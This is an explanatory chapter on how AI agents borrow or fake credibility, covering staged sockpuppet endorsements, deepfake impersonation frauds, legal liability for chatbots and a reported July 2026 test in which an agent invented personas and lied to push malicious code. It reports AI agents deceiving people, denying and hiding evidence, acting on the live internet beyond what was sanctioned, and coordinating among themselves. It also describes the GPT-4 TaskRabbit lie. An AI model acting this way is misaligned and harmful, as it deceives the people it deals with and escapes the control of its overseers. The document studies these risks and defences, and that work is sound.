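An invented persona is weak because its account is new and has no record. An agent can accept the worse treatment newcomers get until the account has built a record, or it can rely on nobody checking. A quicker option is to substitute approval from other people, whom the agent can also invent.

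### Why five endorsements may count as one

Agreement is good evidence when the people who agree could easily have disagreed. Suppose a maintainer thinks a proposed change to his software is as likely to be malicious as safe. A typical reviewer approves 90% of safe changes and 30% of malicious ones. An approval is therefore three times as likely if the change is safe, and it should raise the maintainer's confidence that the change is safe from 50% to 75%. If five reviewers approve it independently, the odds that it is safe become 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, and his confidence should rise to 99.6%.

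Now suppose that one party runs all five accounts, reviews the change once and posts the verdict five times. The maintainer learns only as much as he would from a single review, so his confidence should rise only to 75%. If that party also wrote the change and would have approved it whatever it contained, the five approvals give him no evidence and his confidence should stay at 50%.

A maintainer usually doesn't know who is behind the accounts. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 10% chance that one party runs all of them and has done a single, honest review.

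| Approvals, with no objections | All independent | One party runs all | 10% chance that one party runs all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% | 93% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 75% | 87% |

In the last column, 20 approvals are less convincing than five. Even if the change is safe, 20 independent reviewers have only a 12% chance of all approving it, so as unanimous approvals accumulate, it becomes more likely that one party controls the accounts. The calculation still overstates the approvals' value as evidence, because it assumes that fake accounts are no more common around malicious changes than around safe ones.

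Separate owners don't guarantee independence either. Two honest reviewers who put the same change to the same AI model may both repeat its mistake.

### The incident of July 2026

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an agent had used personas and a staged endorsement on real software developers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it was testing how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure everything the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block their use in cyberattacks.

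Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of them, across nine of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort.

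That agent found myNetwork, a network-scanning program on GitHub, and mistakenly thought it was connected to the simulated network. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), one reason was that the developer's email domain also appeared in the test environment. The agent decided to get malicious code into the program. It could write the code itself but needed a maintainer to accept it.

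The agent researched the maintainers, opened an account named miraholt31, and used it to propose what it called a fix for a crash. It emailed the maintainers under invented names, and The Decoder reports that it switched to Danish to deceive a maintainer who spoke the language. It also left a false notice for other AI agents that the project had approved the change and only had to merge it.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, spotted the malicious code. He told Reuters, in an interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that he was looking for projects to contribute to because employers had turned him down for more than 20 internships. He publicly warned that the change contained hidden malware. The agent denied it, rewrote the change to remove the evidence, and claimed the malicious part was left over from private testing.

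A second account then joined the discussion as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany who used the program. She said she had reviewed the code herself and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from the Institute's technical report that includes a summary of the model's reasoning at this point. The agent planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

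The two replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. SC Media reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed his original conclusion. NDTV's version of the interview mentions only the check with Claude. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until the Institute contacted him.

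The Institute found out on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### What stopped the attempt

Demir took two fake accounts for people and was wrong about who had written the code, but he still judged the code correctly because he had examined it. A check of legal identity might have deterred the agent, but it wouldn't have shown whether the code was safe. A programmer whose identity has been verified can still submit malicious code, and so can one with a record of useful changes, as Jia Tan did with xz.

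The earlier example shows why inspection can outweigh endorsements. Suppose that what Demir saw in the code was 100 times as likely to appear in a malicious change as in a safe one. Even if both accounts had belonged to independent reviewers, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the change was malicious should still have ended up about 92% confident that it was. Demir's moment of doubt suggests that people don't always weigh the evidence this way, especially when two strangers contradict them in public.

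Inspection worked here because anyone could read the code and run it. With many requests, there is nothing similar to check. If five invented removal firms assure the van driver that the tenant always pays on time, he can't find out before Friday whether she will keep her promise to pay. He would have to check whether the firms exist, or ask for the money in advance.

The defence also depended on luck. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but Demir, who had no role in the project, had already warned against it. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Some of the agent's malicious code did run when a suspicious user tested it, briefly giving the agent access to that user's isolated environment, according to the diagram that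 Willison reproduces. If the user had run the same test on an ordinary computer, the agent could have gained much more access.

The Mythos 5 agent was trying to get code into one particular developer's software, so one alert reader was enough to stop it. An attacker who could use any of several projects would be harder to stop, just as an agent gets past email checks more easily when it can use any provider.

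It also moved quickly. The Institute's timeline of the whole sequence covers 34.5 hours, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust before using it. In both cases, extra accounts pressed a maintainer to give way. Because the July attempt was so short, its failure is weak evidence about personas with long, useful records.

GitHub provided another check by suspending one account after an agent used it to create several malicious projects. SC Media reports that the agent submitted an appeal. On the optimistic view, language models have this kind of knowledge of how institutions handle complaints. But the agents also made other accounts, so suspending one didn't end the activity.

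### What the agent was told and what it believed

The Institute urges caution about drawing general conclusions, since it saw only a few events under unusual conditions. The agents' task was to hack, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone or not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended limits. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed.

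Experts disagree about how surprising this is. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds it more telling that agents from several developers have repeatedly used methods that were useful but unauthorised. He infers that the tendency may be hard to train away.

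On either reading, the agent chose deception without anyone suggesting it. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* notes that the agent's main strategy was social, unlike in the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the preceding weeks, including the one with the PyPI account.

The evidence about its motives is less direct. The remark about timing comes from a smaller model's summary of Mythos 5's reasoning, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect why it acts. At one point, the summarising model appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it wouldn't assist with plans involving social engineering. The Institute took this as evidence that the underlying reasoning was deceptive.

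It is also unclear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. While inventing people of its own, it referred to the real maintainers as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much this belief mattered. They replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious change. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

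With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

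Mythos 5 also had poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that he was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Even if he had convinced the agent that he was real, it might not have stopped.

In Anthropic's own replays, the difference between models was larger. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The frequency of the behaviour elsewhere therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the details of the test.

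AISI (2026) announced its investigation on 23 October, the day Anthropic published its analysis. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. Until METR reports, the main analyses come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used AI-written personas to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Members were not told about the experiment until April 2025, when the forum's moderators disclosed it after hearing about it from the team.

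The comments came from accounts that passed for ordinary users. Some claimed experience that gave their arguments extra weight. One commenter claimed to be a male rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the model writing the comment could tailor its argument to them.

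In a draft titled *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers claimed that the AI's comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. Tailored comments succeeded about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, so the guesses about each poster added very little. Extra information about people didn't help in the university phishing trial either. The researchers also claimed that no user had said they suspected AI was writing the comments.

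These figures don't show how much the personas contributed. The experiment didn't compare comments that included an invented biography with similar comments that left it out, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI arguments persuade people well without one. People who post on r/changemyview have also asked for counterarguments, so they were already willing to consider what the agent wrote. A delta records that someone reported a change of view during a discussion, and that change may not last.

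The moderators objected that the team had experimented on people without their consent and had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content. They pointed out that OpenAI had used old discussions from the same forum to test persuasion without posting there. The team had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

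The researchers replied that they had reviewed every comment before posting it and that the experiment could help platforms defend against malicious uses of the same technique. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. The team then decided not to publish. No journal has reviewed the results, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments on persuasion, even though the setting was more realistic.

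### From a few personas to a swarm

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026), Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues consider what might happen if somebody ran thousands of personas together. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. They argue that the main danger is a false consensus, because people often judge what is normal or true by what others around them seem to think.

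The article presents a warning and policy proposals, and reports no new experiment. It combines findings about separate parts of the problem, such as the persuasiveness of language models and their ability to coordinate in simulations. It doesn't document a complete swarm that changed an election or a population's opinions.

Researchers have found simpler networks in use. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and reply to each other. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had posted the model's standard refusals, which identified it as an AI. A more careful operator would have avoided that mistake, so other networks probably remain undetected. The study did not measure whether the accounts persuaded anyone.

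Earlier campaigns give some reason to doubt that fake accounts have much effect. Eady and colleagues studied Russia's influence campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, with no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. AI personas might be more persuasive because they could hold a long conversation with every reader, which the human workers who ran that campaign couldn't do, but users would still have to come across them and reply.

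A larger swarm is also easier to expose. If a platform has an independent 5% chance of tracing each persona to its operator, a single persona will probably go untraced, but the platform has a 64% chance of tracing at least one of 20. If the personas have all endorsed each other, one discovery can discredit the rest.

Coordination no longer seems to be a serious obstacle for agents. In the Institute's test, agents in separate runs discovered each other on GitHub, though no one had told them to cooperate. The Record reports that one wrote rules for the others on sharing a limited service and asked them to pass on any solutions. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's researchers described similar behaviour among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents used an internal software system as a message board and set up another board after the company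 deleted the first. But these agents were mostly organising work among themselves. When the Mythos 5 agent tried to manufacture public support, it used two accounts against one student and failed.

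## Impersonation of real people and organisations

An invented engineer like Lena Brandt starts with no reputation. Impersonation, which means posing as a real person or organisation, lets an agent use a reputation that someone else has earned. If an agent rings the building manager in a tenant's voice, it doesn't have to build trust first, because he has known the tenant for years. Impersonation also helps the agent get help from the one person its goal depends on, which is where an unknown agent is weakest. But if the manager rings the real tenant, she can tell him that she never called.

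### Where an impersonation can fail

An impersonation succeeds only if four conditions are met. The voice, face or writing must be close enough to the real person's. The message must come through a channel the target wouldn't find odd. The request must be one the real person could plausibly make. The target must then act on it without checking with the real person.

AI helps with some parts of impersonation more than others. Imitating someone's face or voice requires recordings, which are easier to find for a finance director who speaks at conferences than for a tenant. A language model's knowledge of institutions is most useful for making a request plausible. Neither capability does much to stop the target from confirming the request with the real person, which depends on the target's habits and on whether the real person answers the phone.

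Suppose that the likeness convinces 80% of targets, that half of those accept the channel, and that half of those who accept it find the request plausible. If half of the remaining 20% check with the real person first, the impersonation succeeds 10% of the time. A likeness that convinced every target would raise the success rate only to 12.5%, while persuading 90% of the remaining targets to check would cut it to 2%.

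### How well people recognise cloned voices and faces

People are poor at noticing that a voice is a clone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. In one experiment, 304 listeners who didn't know that some of the voices were artificial heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs from one real speaker, 83% of pairs of a real voice and its clone, and 11% of pairs from two real people with similar voices.

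Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They judged 39% of the clones to be real and 33% of the real voices to be AI-generated. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer and unscripted ones, so they might do better on a real phone call. They also didn't know the speakers, and a manager who has talked to the tenant for years might notice something a stranger would miss, though he wouldn't be listening for a fake.

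A larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on speech from 138 systems. Speech from commercial systems was among the hardest to detect. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but didn't make listeners better at identifying them.

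*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of deepfake faces in still images and concludes that untrained people tend to do little better than guess when the fakes are good. Recorded video gives people more clues. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers missed 108 of 390 deepfake videos and wrongly rejected 82 of 390 real ones. They judged the deepfakes less accurately but were just as confident about them, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they should check.

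| Study | People | Material | Fakes judged correctly | Genuine items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Cloned voices | 61% | 67% |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | 1,768 | Artificial voices | 71% | 64% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | Recorded video | 72% | 79% |

These participants knew they were looking for fakes. Someone answering a call at work usually isn't looking for them, so the table probably overstates how often people would notice a fake in practice.

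There is much less evidence on live video. A researcher writing in Fortune (2025) expected software to generate entire participants in video calls in real time. Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, and to watch for distortions. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tests such requests against live face swaps, but it uses only two face-swapping tools and six subjects from one broad ethnic group, so it can't establish how reliable the advice is.

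Software can also look for fakes during a call. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports 82.5% accuracy from tracking where the other person looks. If that detector made errors equally often on real and fake calls, and one call in 1,000 were fake, it would wrongly flag about 175 genuine calls in every 1,000 calls. Its developers warn that it could misclassify people with a squint. *Is this real?* found that people told deepfakes from real videos rather well, while the better of two algorithms performed close to chance.

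### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video call with a fake finance director. The fraud began with a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), but dropped his doubts after the call, where the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. Police said everyone else on the call was an impersonation, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported.

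In *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said police believed the fraudsters had made the video for the call beforehand from public recordings. The fraudsters did not interact with the employee during the call. They ended it on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The Standard reports that they also held one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff, which is hard to reconcile with the government's account unless those were recordings too.

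The likeness therefore only had to convince someone who was watching it. A single unexpected question would probably have exposed it, but a junior employee may hesitate to interrupt a finance director in front of several colleagues. The fake colleagues also seemed to confirm independently that the meeting was genuine, but one party had supplied them all, as with the invented reviewers in the July 2026 incident.

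The employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week and learned of the fraud only when he later raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. A call to headquarters before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss, and a call after the first might still have prevented most of it, since the transfers averaged about HK$13 million.

People ran this operation and used AI to make the video, so it doesn't show that an agent could have done the same alone. The fraudsters needed five bank accounts to receive the money. An agent that fooled the employee would still have to get past know-your-customer checks or find someone to lend it accounts.

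Hong Kong's police recorded a second video-conference fraud in May 2024. After a meeting of almost 30 minutes with a fake finance director, an employee of a trading company transferred nearly HK$4 million. The government again attributes this fraud to a person who played altered recordings. These video-conference frauds were two of only three deepfake fraud cases the police had received since they began counting in 2023. The third involved forged identities in online loan applications.

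### Impersonation of officials

Impostors have also used cloned voices to pose as politicians and officials. Just before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. According to Barrington and colleagues, a political consultant was responsible for the call, and a magician made the audio for $150. A recording sent to that many people can work even if most recognise it as fake.

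In May 2025, the FBI warned of a more targeted campaign, in which impostors posed as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were also current or former officials. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published that December, traces the activity back to at least 2023 and adds White House and Cabinet officials, state officials and members of Congress to those impersonated.

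The impostors briefly discuss a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted messaging app. They might then offer a meeting with the president, or ask for a passport copy, a bank transfer or an introduction to someone else. Some ask for an authentication code that gives them access to the target's contacts, which they can use to approach their next target.

In July 2026, the FBI warned that scammers were posing as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online fraud. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) describes AI-generated videos of a senior FBI official that directed viewers to a copy of the centre's website. The targets had already lost money to a scam, and a victim who has just filed a complaint expects to hear from the FBI, so an impostor's request seems plausible.

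Before the American midterm elections of 2026, the FBI warned of fake candidates and campaigns that collected donations and personal data. Help Net Security's *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026) also reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, accused Russia of forging the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC.

In each of these cases, the sources describe people or states using AI as a tool, not an agent that chose its own targets and ran the deception alone. The cases show what people can achieve with a good likeness. The closest case involving an agent is the one at Fedora, but it was unclear who controlled that agent, and it apparently used a contributor's login rather than an imitated voice or face.

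### How much of the loss involves AI

In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), AI accounts for a small share of reported losses, particularly in the categories closest to impersonation. One such category is business email compromise, in which fraudsters use fake or hijacked business messages, often in an executive's name, to redirect payments.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
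|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All crime reported to the centre | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The confidence-fraud figure includes more than $5 million from "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

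These shares are based on victims' reports, and victims who never realised that a voice was artificial can't mention it. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't know how far AI was involved. Conversely, some complainants may blame AI mistakenly. But even if the true share for government impersonation were ten times the reported one, it would be below 9%. Most of these frauds evidently don't need a cloned voice, because a believable request through a plausible channel is enough to deceive the victim.

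### What the defences cost honest people

The FBI's main advice is to find a number for the supposed caller independently and ring it. A better voice clone can't defeat this check, because the call goes to the real person. But a firm that handles 2,000 payment requests a year and spends five minutes confirming each would need about 167 hours a year. If it rang back only for the largest 5%, it would need about eight hours, but an impostor could then ask for smaller sums. Genuine requests would also be delayed whenever the person who made them couldn't be reached.

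A firm can require a second employee to approve large payments, though this takes more staff time and slows urgent payments. This works best when the second employee judges the request separately. If two employees each have a 50% chance of believing a fake and their judgments are independent, both will believe it 25% of the time. If both attend the same fake meeting, the figure could be close to 50%. The Standard reports that the fraudsters who targeted Arup had told other employees to attend, so a second approval might not have helped.

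Families can agree on a secret word, as the FBI suggests. This costs almost nothing, but they have to choose the word in advance, remember it in a crisis and replace it once anyone has said it to an impostor. Secret words suit large firms less well, because a word shared by 500 employees will probably leak, while a separate word for each pair would require 124,750 words. People who know each other can sometimes improvise a check. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* describes how a Ferrari executive stopped a voice-clone attack in 2024 by asking the caller a question. This works only if the answer isn't online and a genuine caller remembers it.

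A signed message carries a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A computer can check the signature in a fraction of a second, but both sides have to set up compatible software, and an honest person who loses the key can't sign. A signature also doesn't help if an impostor has taken over the device that holds the key.

These defences also take time from an honest agent's principal. The tenant asked her agent to arrange the move so that she wouldn't have to. If the building manager, the removal firm and the insurer each ring her to confirm, she saves less time. She could let the agent answer these calls, but then the callers would have no independent confirmation.

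### Whether people come to distrust genuine messages

Impersonation might make later impersonation harder by teaching people to doubt what they hear. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* offers the most direct evidence. Compared with a 2021 baseline, people correctly identified fake speech about as often (71.2%, against 72.9%), but they correctly identified real speech less often (64.1%, down from 72.7%). The study interprets this as growing scepticism rather than a declining ability to hear flaws in artificial speech.

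Scepticism may explain only part of the change. If half the clips in each test were fake, the share of all clips that people called fake rose only from about 50% to 54%. Fakes have also become more realistic, so accuracy may have fallen partly because real and artificial voices are harder to tell apart. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, by contrast, listeners consistently leaned towards calling voice clones human. Participants in an experiment also face no consequences for wrongly calling a clip fake, but an employee who hangs up on the real finance director might.

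Some loss of trust would be reasonable. If we treat the median results of Barrington and colleagues as rough probabilities, a call from the tenant is about nine times as likely to sound like her as a call from an impostor with a similar voice, but only 1.2 times as likely as a call that uses a clone of her voice. If the manager thinks that one in ten unexpected calls in her name is false, recognising her voice should raise his confidence that she is calling from 90% to about 99% when impostors can use only their own voices, but only to about 92% when they all use clones.

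Fraud figures provide no evidence yet that people have become much harder to fool. MeriTalk's *FBI Reports Surge in Government Impersonation Scams, $798M in Losses* (2026) reports that complaints of government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses from $406 million to $798 million. The average loss per complaint therefore increased slightly, from about $23,400 to $24,600. These figures are inconclusive because they don't include attempts that people ignored and never reported.

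If distrust does spread, it will harm honest agents too. The FBI advises people who hear from someone they know on a new number or platform to verify the new contact through a source they already trust. An honest agent that writes to a property manager from its own address on a tenant's behalf fits that description. Writing fluently won't help the agent seem trustworthy, because scams now largely lack the clumsy mistakes that used to give them away.

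How much suspicion harms an honest agent depends on how people respond to its requests. Suppose the manager receives 100 unexpected requests in tenants' names, 95 of them honest. If he ignores them all, he stops five impostors but also turns away 95 honest tenants or their agents. If he rings each tenant and reaches 80% of them, 76 honest requests succeed and the impostors still fail. An honest agent can therefore do fairly well among suspicious people if its principal answers the phone, but it will look much like an impostor if nobody can confirm its story.

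## Trust lent by a human or earned through service

The building manager may ignore a request from an unknown address, but the tenant can give her agent access to her email. Its request then comes from the address he has on file and appears below years of her earlier messages. Many AI agents don't approach people as strangers, although the argument that credibility limits them assumes they do. An agent can act in its principal's name, pay a person to act for it, or serve a user so well that she comes to rely on what it tells her. None of these requires a forged identity or a long record of dealings with strangers.

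### Acting in a principal's name

When one person authorises another to act for her, the law generally treats what the representative agrees to as her own agreement. Other people can then deal with the representative without knowing anything about him, because they can hold her to the deal. An AI agent can be worth dealing with for the same reason. Suppose an agent asks a van driver to do a $200 job, and he sees a 20% chance that the customer won't pay. If he has nobody to pursue, his average loss is $40. If the same agent makes the request in the name of a tenant whose address he knows, and he could recover the money three times out of four, his average loss falls to $10.

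*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, tested whether a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

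Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

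The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers therefore compensated Moffatt for relying on bad information and didn't decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline, so nobody argued that question at length. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

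Later rulings differ. In June 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves, but the court rejected that defence. The ruling protects people harmed by an AI's statements and is less relevant to people who make deals with one.

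The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result, finding that a developer wasn't bound by its chatbot's promise. A man named Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI can't make legally binding statements by itself and that the developer hadn't authorised this one to make them on its behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG dates the judgment to January 2026 and says neither side appealed, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) gives 29 December 2025.

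The facts explain some of the difference. Moffatt asked an airline's own chatbot about that airline's fares, a subject the airline had put it there to discuss. Liang was using a general assistant, and few people would think its developer had agreed to pay 100,000 yuan if an answer was wrong. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a company shapes how much reliance is reasonable when it decides where a chatbot appears, which subjects it covers and what account information it can see. A customer has more reason to believe a chatbot that greets her by name inside her account than one on a public page. The article also cautions that a company isn't bound by every wrong answer.

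### How far the principal's standing goes

An agent can't borrow more trust than its principal has. A building manager who will unlock the lift for a tenant but wouldn't lend her a master key won't lend one to her agent either. If she has a history of unpaid bills, he will be wary of her agent too. The principal's position matters more than the agent's skill, so an agent with access to a finance director's mailbox could do far more than the tenant's agent.

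The manager may accept a request that the tenant never authorised. Suppose she asks her agent only to book the lift, but it also asks the manager to let a visitor into her flat. He sees her usual address and a plausible request, so he may well agree. She can stop it if he rings her, but he has less reason to ring when nothing looks wrong. Her liability may settle who pays for any damage, but it doesn't prevent the damage. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has warned firms to prepare for agents that exceed what their users intended. With signed credentials, the manager could see exactly what the tenant has approved.

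A principal can also try to take back what its agent said. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* describes how Zack Giacomelli negotiated by text with "Quinn from BMW Toronto", who offered $27,162.79 for his car. A sales representative then rang to say that Quinn was an AI that had made a mistake and that the real offer was $20,000. The dealer honoured the original offer after the broadcaster CBC asked about it. The sales manager blamed a miscommunication by an employee and said the dealer had meant Quinn only to relay offers made by people. The case shows how concern for reputation can hold a dealer to its agent's offer, but no court ruled on whether the offer was legally binding.

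Companies can withdraw a false statement more easily when nobody has paid anything yet. In April 2025, a support bot for the coding tool Cursor told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and a co-founder soon said so publicly, but by then the claim had spread on two popular forums. People believed the bot because it answered through Cursor's support channel.

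A principal has good reason to keep its agent's permissions narrow. If an agent sends 40 messages a week in the tenant's name and each has an independent 1% chance of embarrassing her, the chance of at least one embarrassment a week is about 33%. She can change her password and warn her contacts only after she notices the problem. Borrowed trust is therefore most useful to an agent that needs one quick act from somebody who already trusts its principal, such as the building manager, whom an unknown agent can hardly reach.

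### The TaskRabbit test

An agent can also hire someone to do what it can't. The best-known example is a test of early versions of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR. The team was studying whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker provided the answer.

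ARC Evals' longer account, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much the evaluators contributed. They told the model in its prompt to hire a human to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its clicks and described each page to it in text.

The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with a note that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and, when another appeared, asked the question about robots. The model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. After the worker answered the last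 puzzle, the model left a five-star review and a tip. By the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test rather than bother the worker again.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) stresses this heavy human support but points out that the model itself chose to lie. The evaluators' account supports this, although they had already given the model a false name to use. Nobody knows whether the lie was necessary, since no other worker received an honest answer to the same question. This worker had opened the account and solved one puzzle before asking, so the belief that a human was paying, if the worker held it at all, can't have mattered much to those first two tasks.

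The evaluators supplied most of the standing the model needed. On TaskRabbit, the worker saw a customer with an account and a means of payment, and had little to lose. OpenAI reported that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources. The test is also dated, because the model couldn't process images, while the agents Roundtable tested in 2025 solved many CAPTCHAs themselves.

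### Marketplaces where agents hire people

On 1 February 2026, two founders launched RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people for tasks such as deliveries, photography and attending events. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that workers list their skills and hourly rates and are paid in cryptocurrency. An agent therefore doesn't need its own bank account to hire someone, which removes one of the obstacles that know-your-customer checks create. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke.

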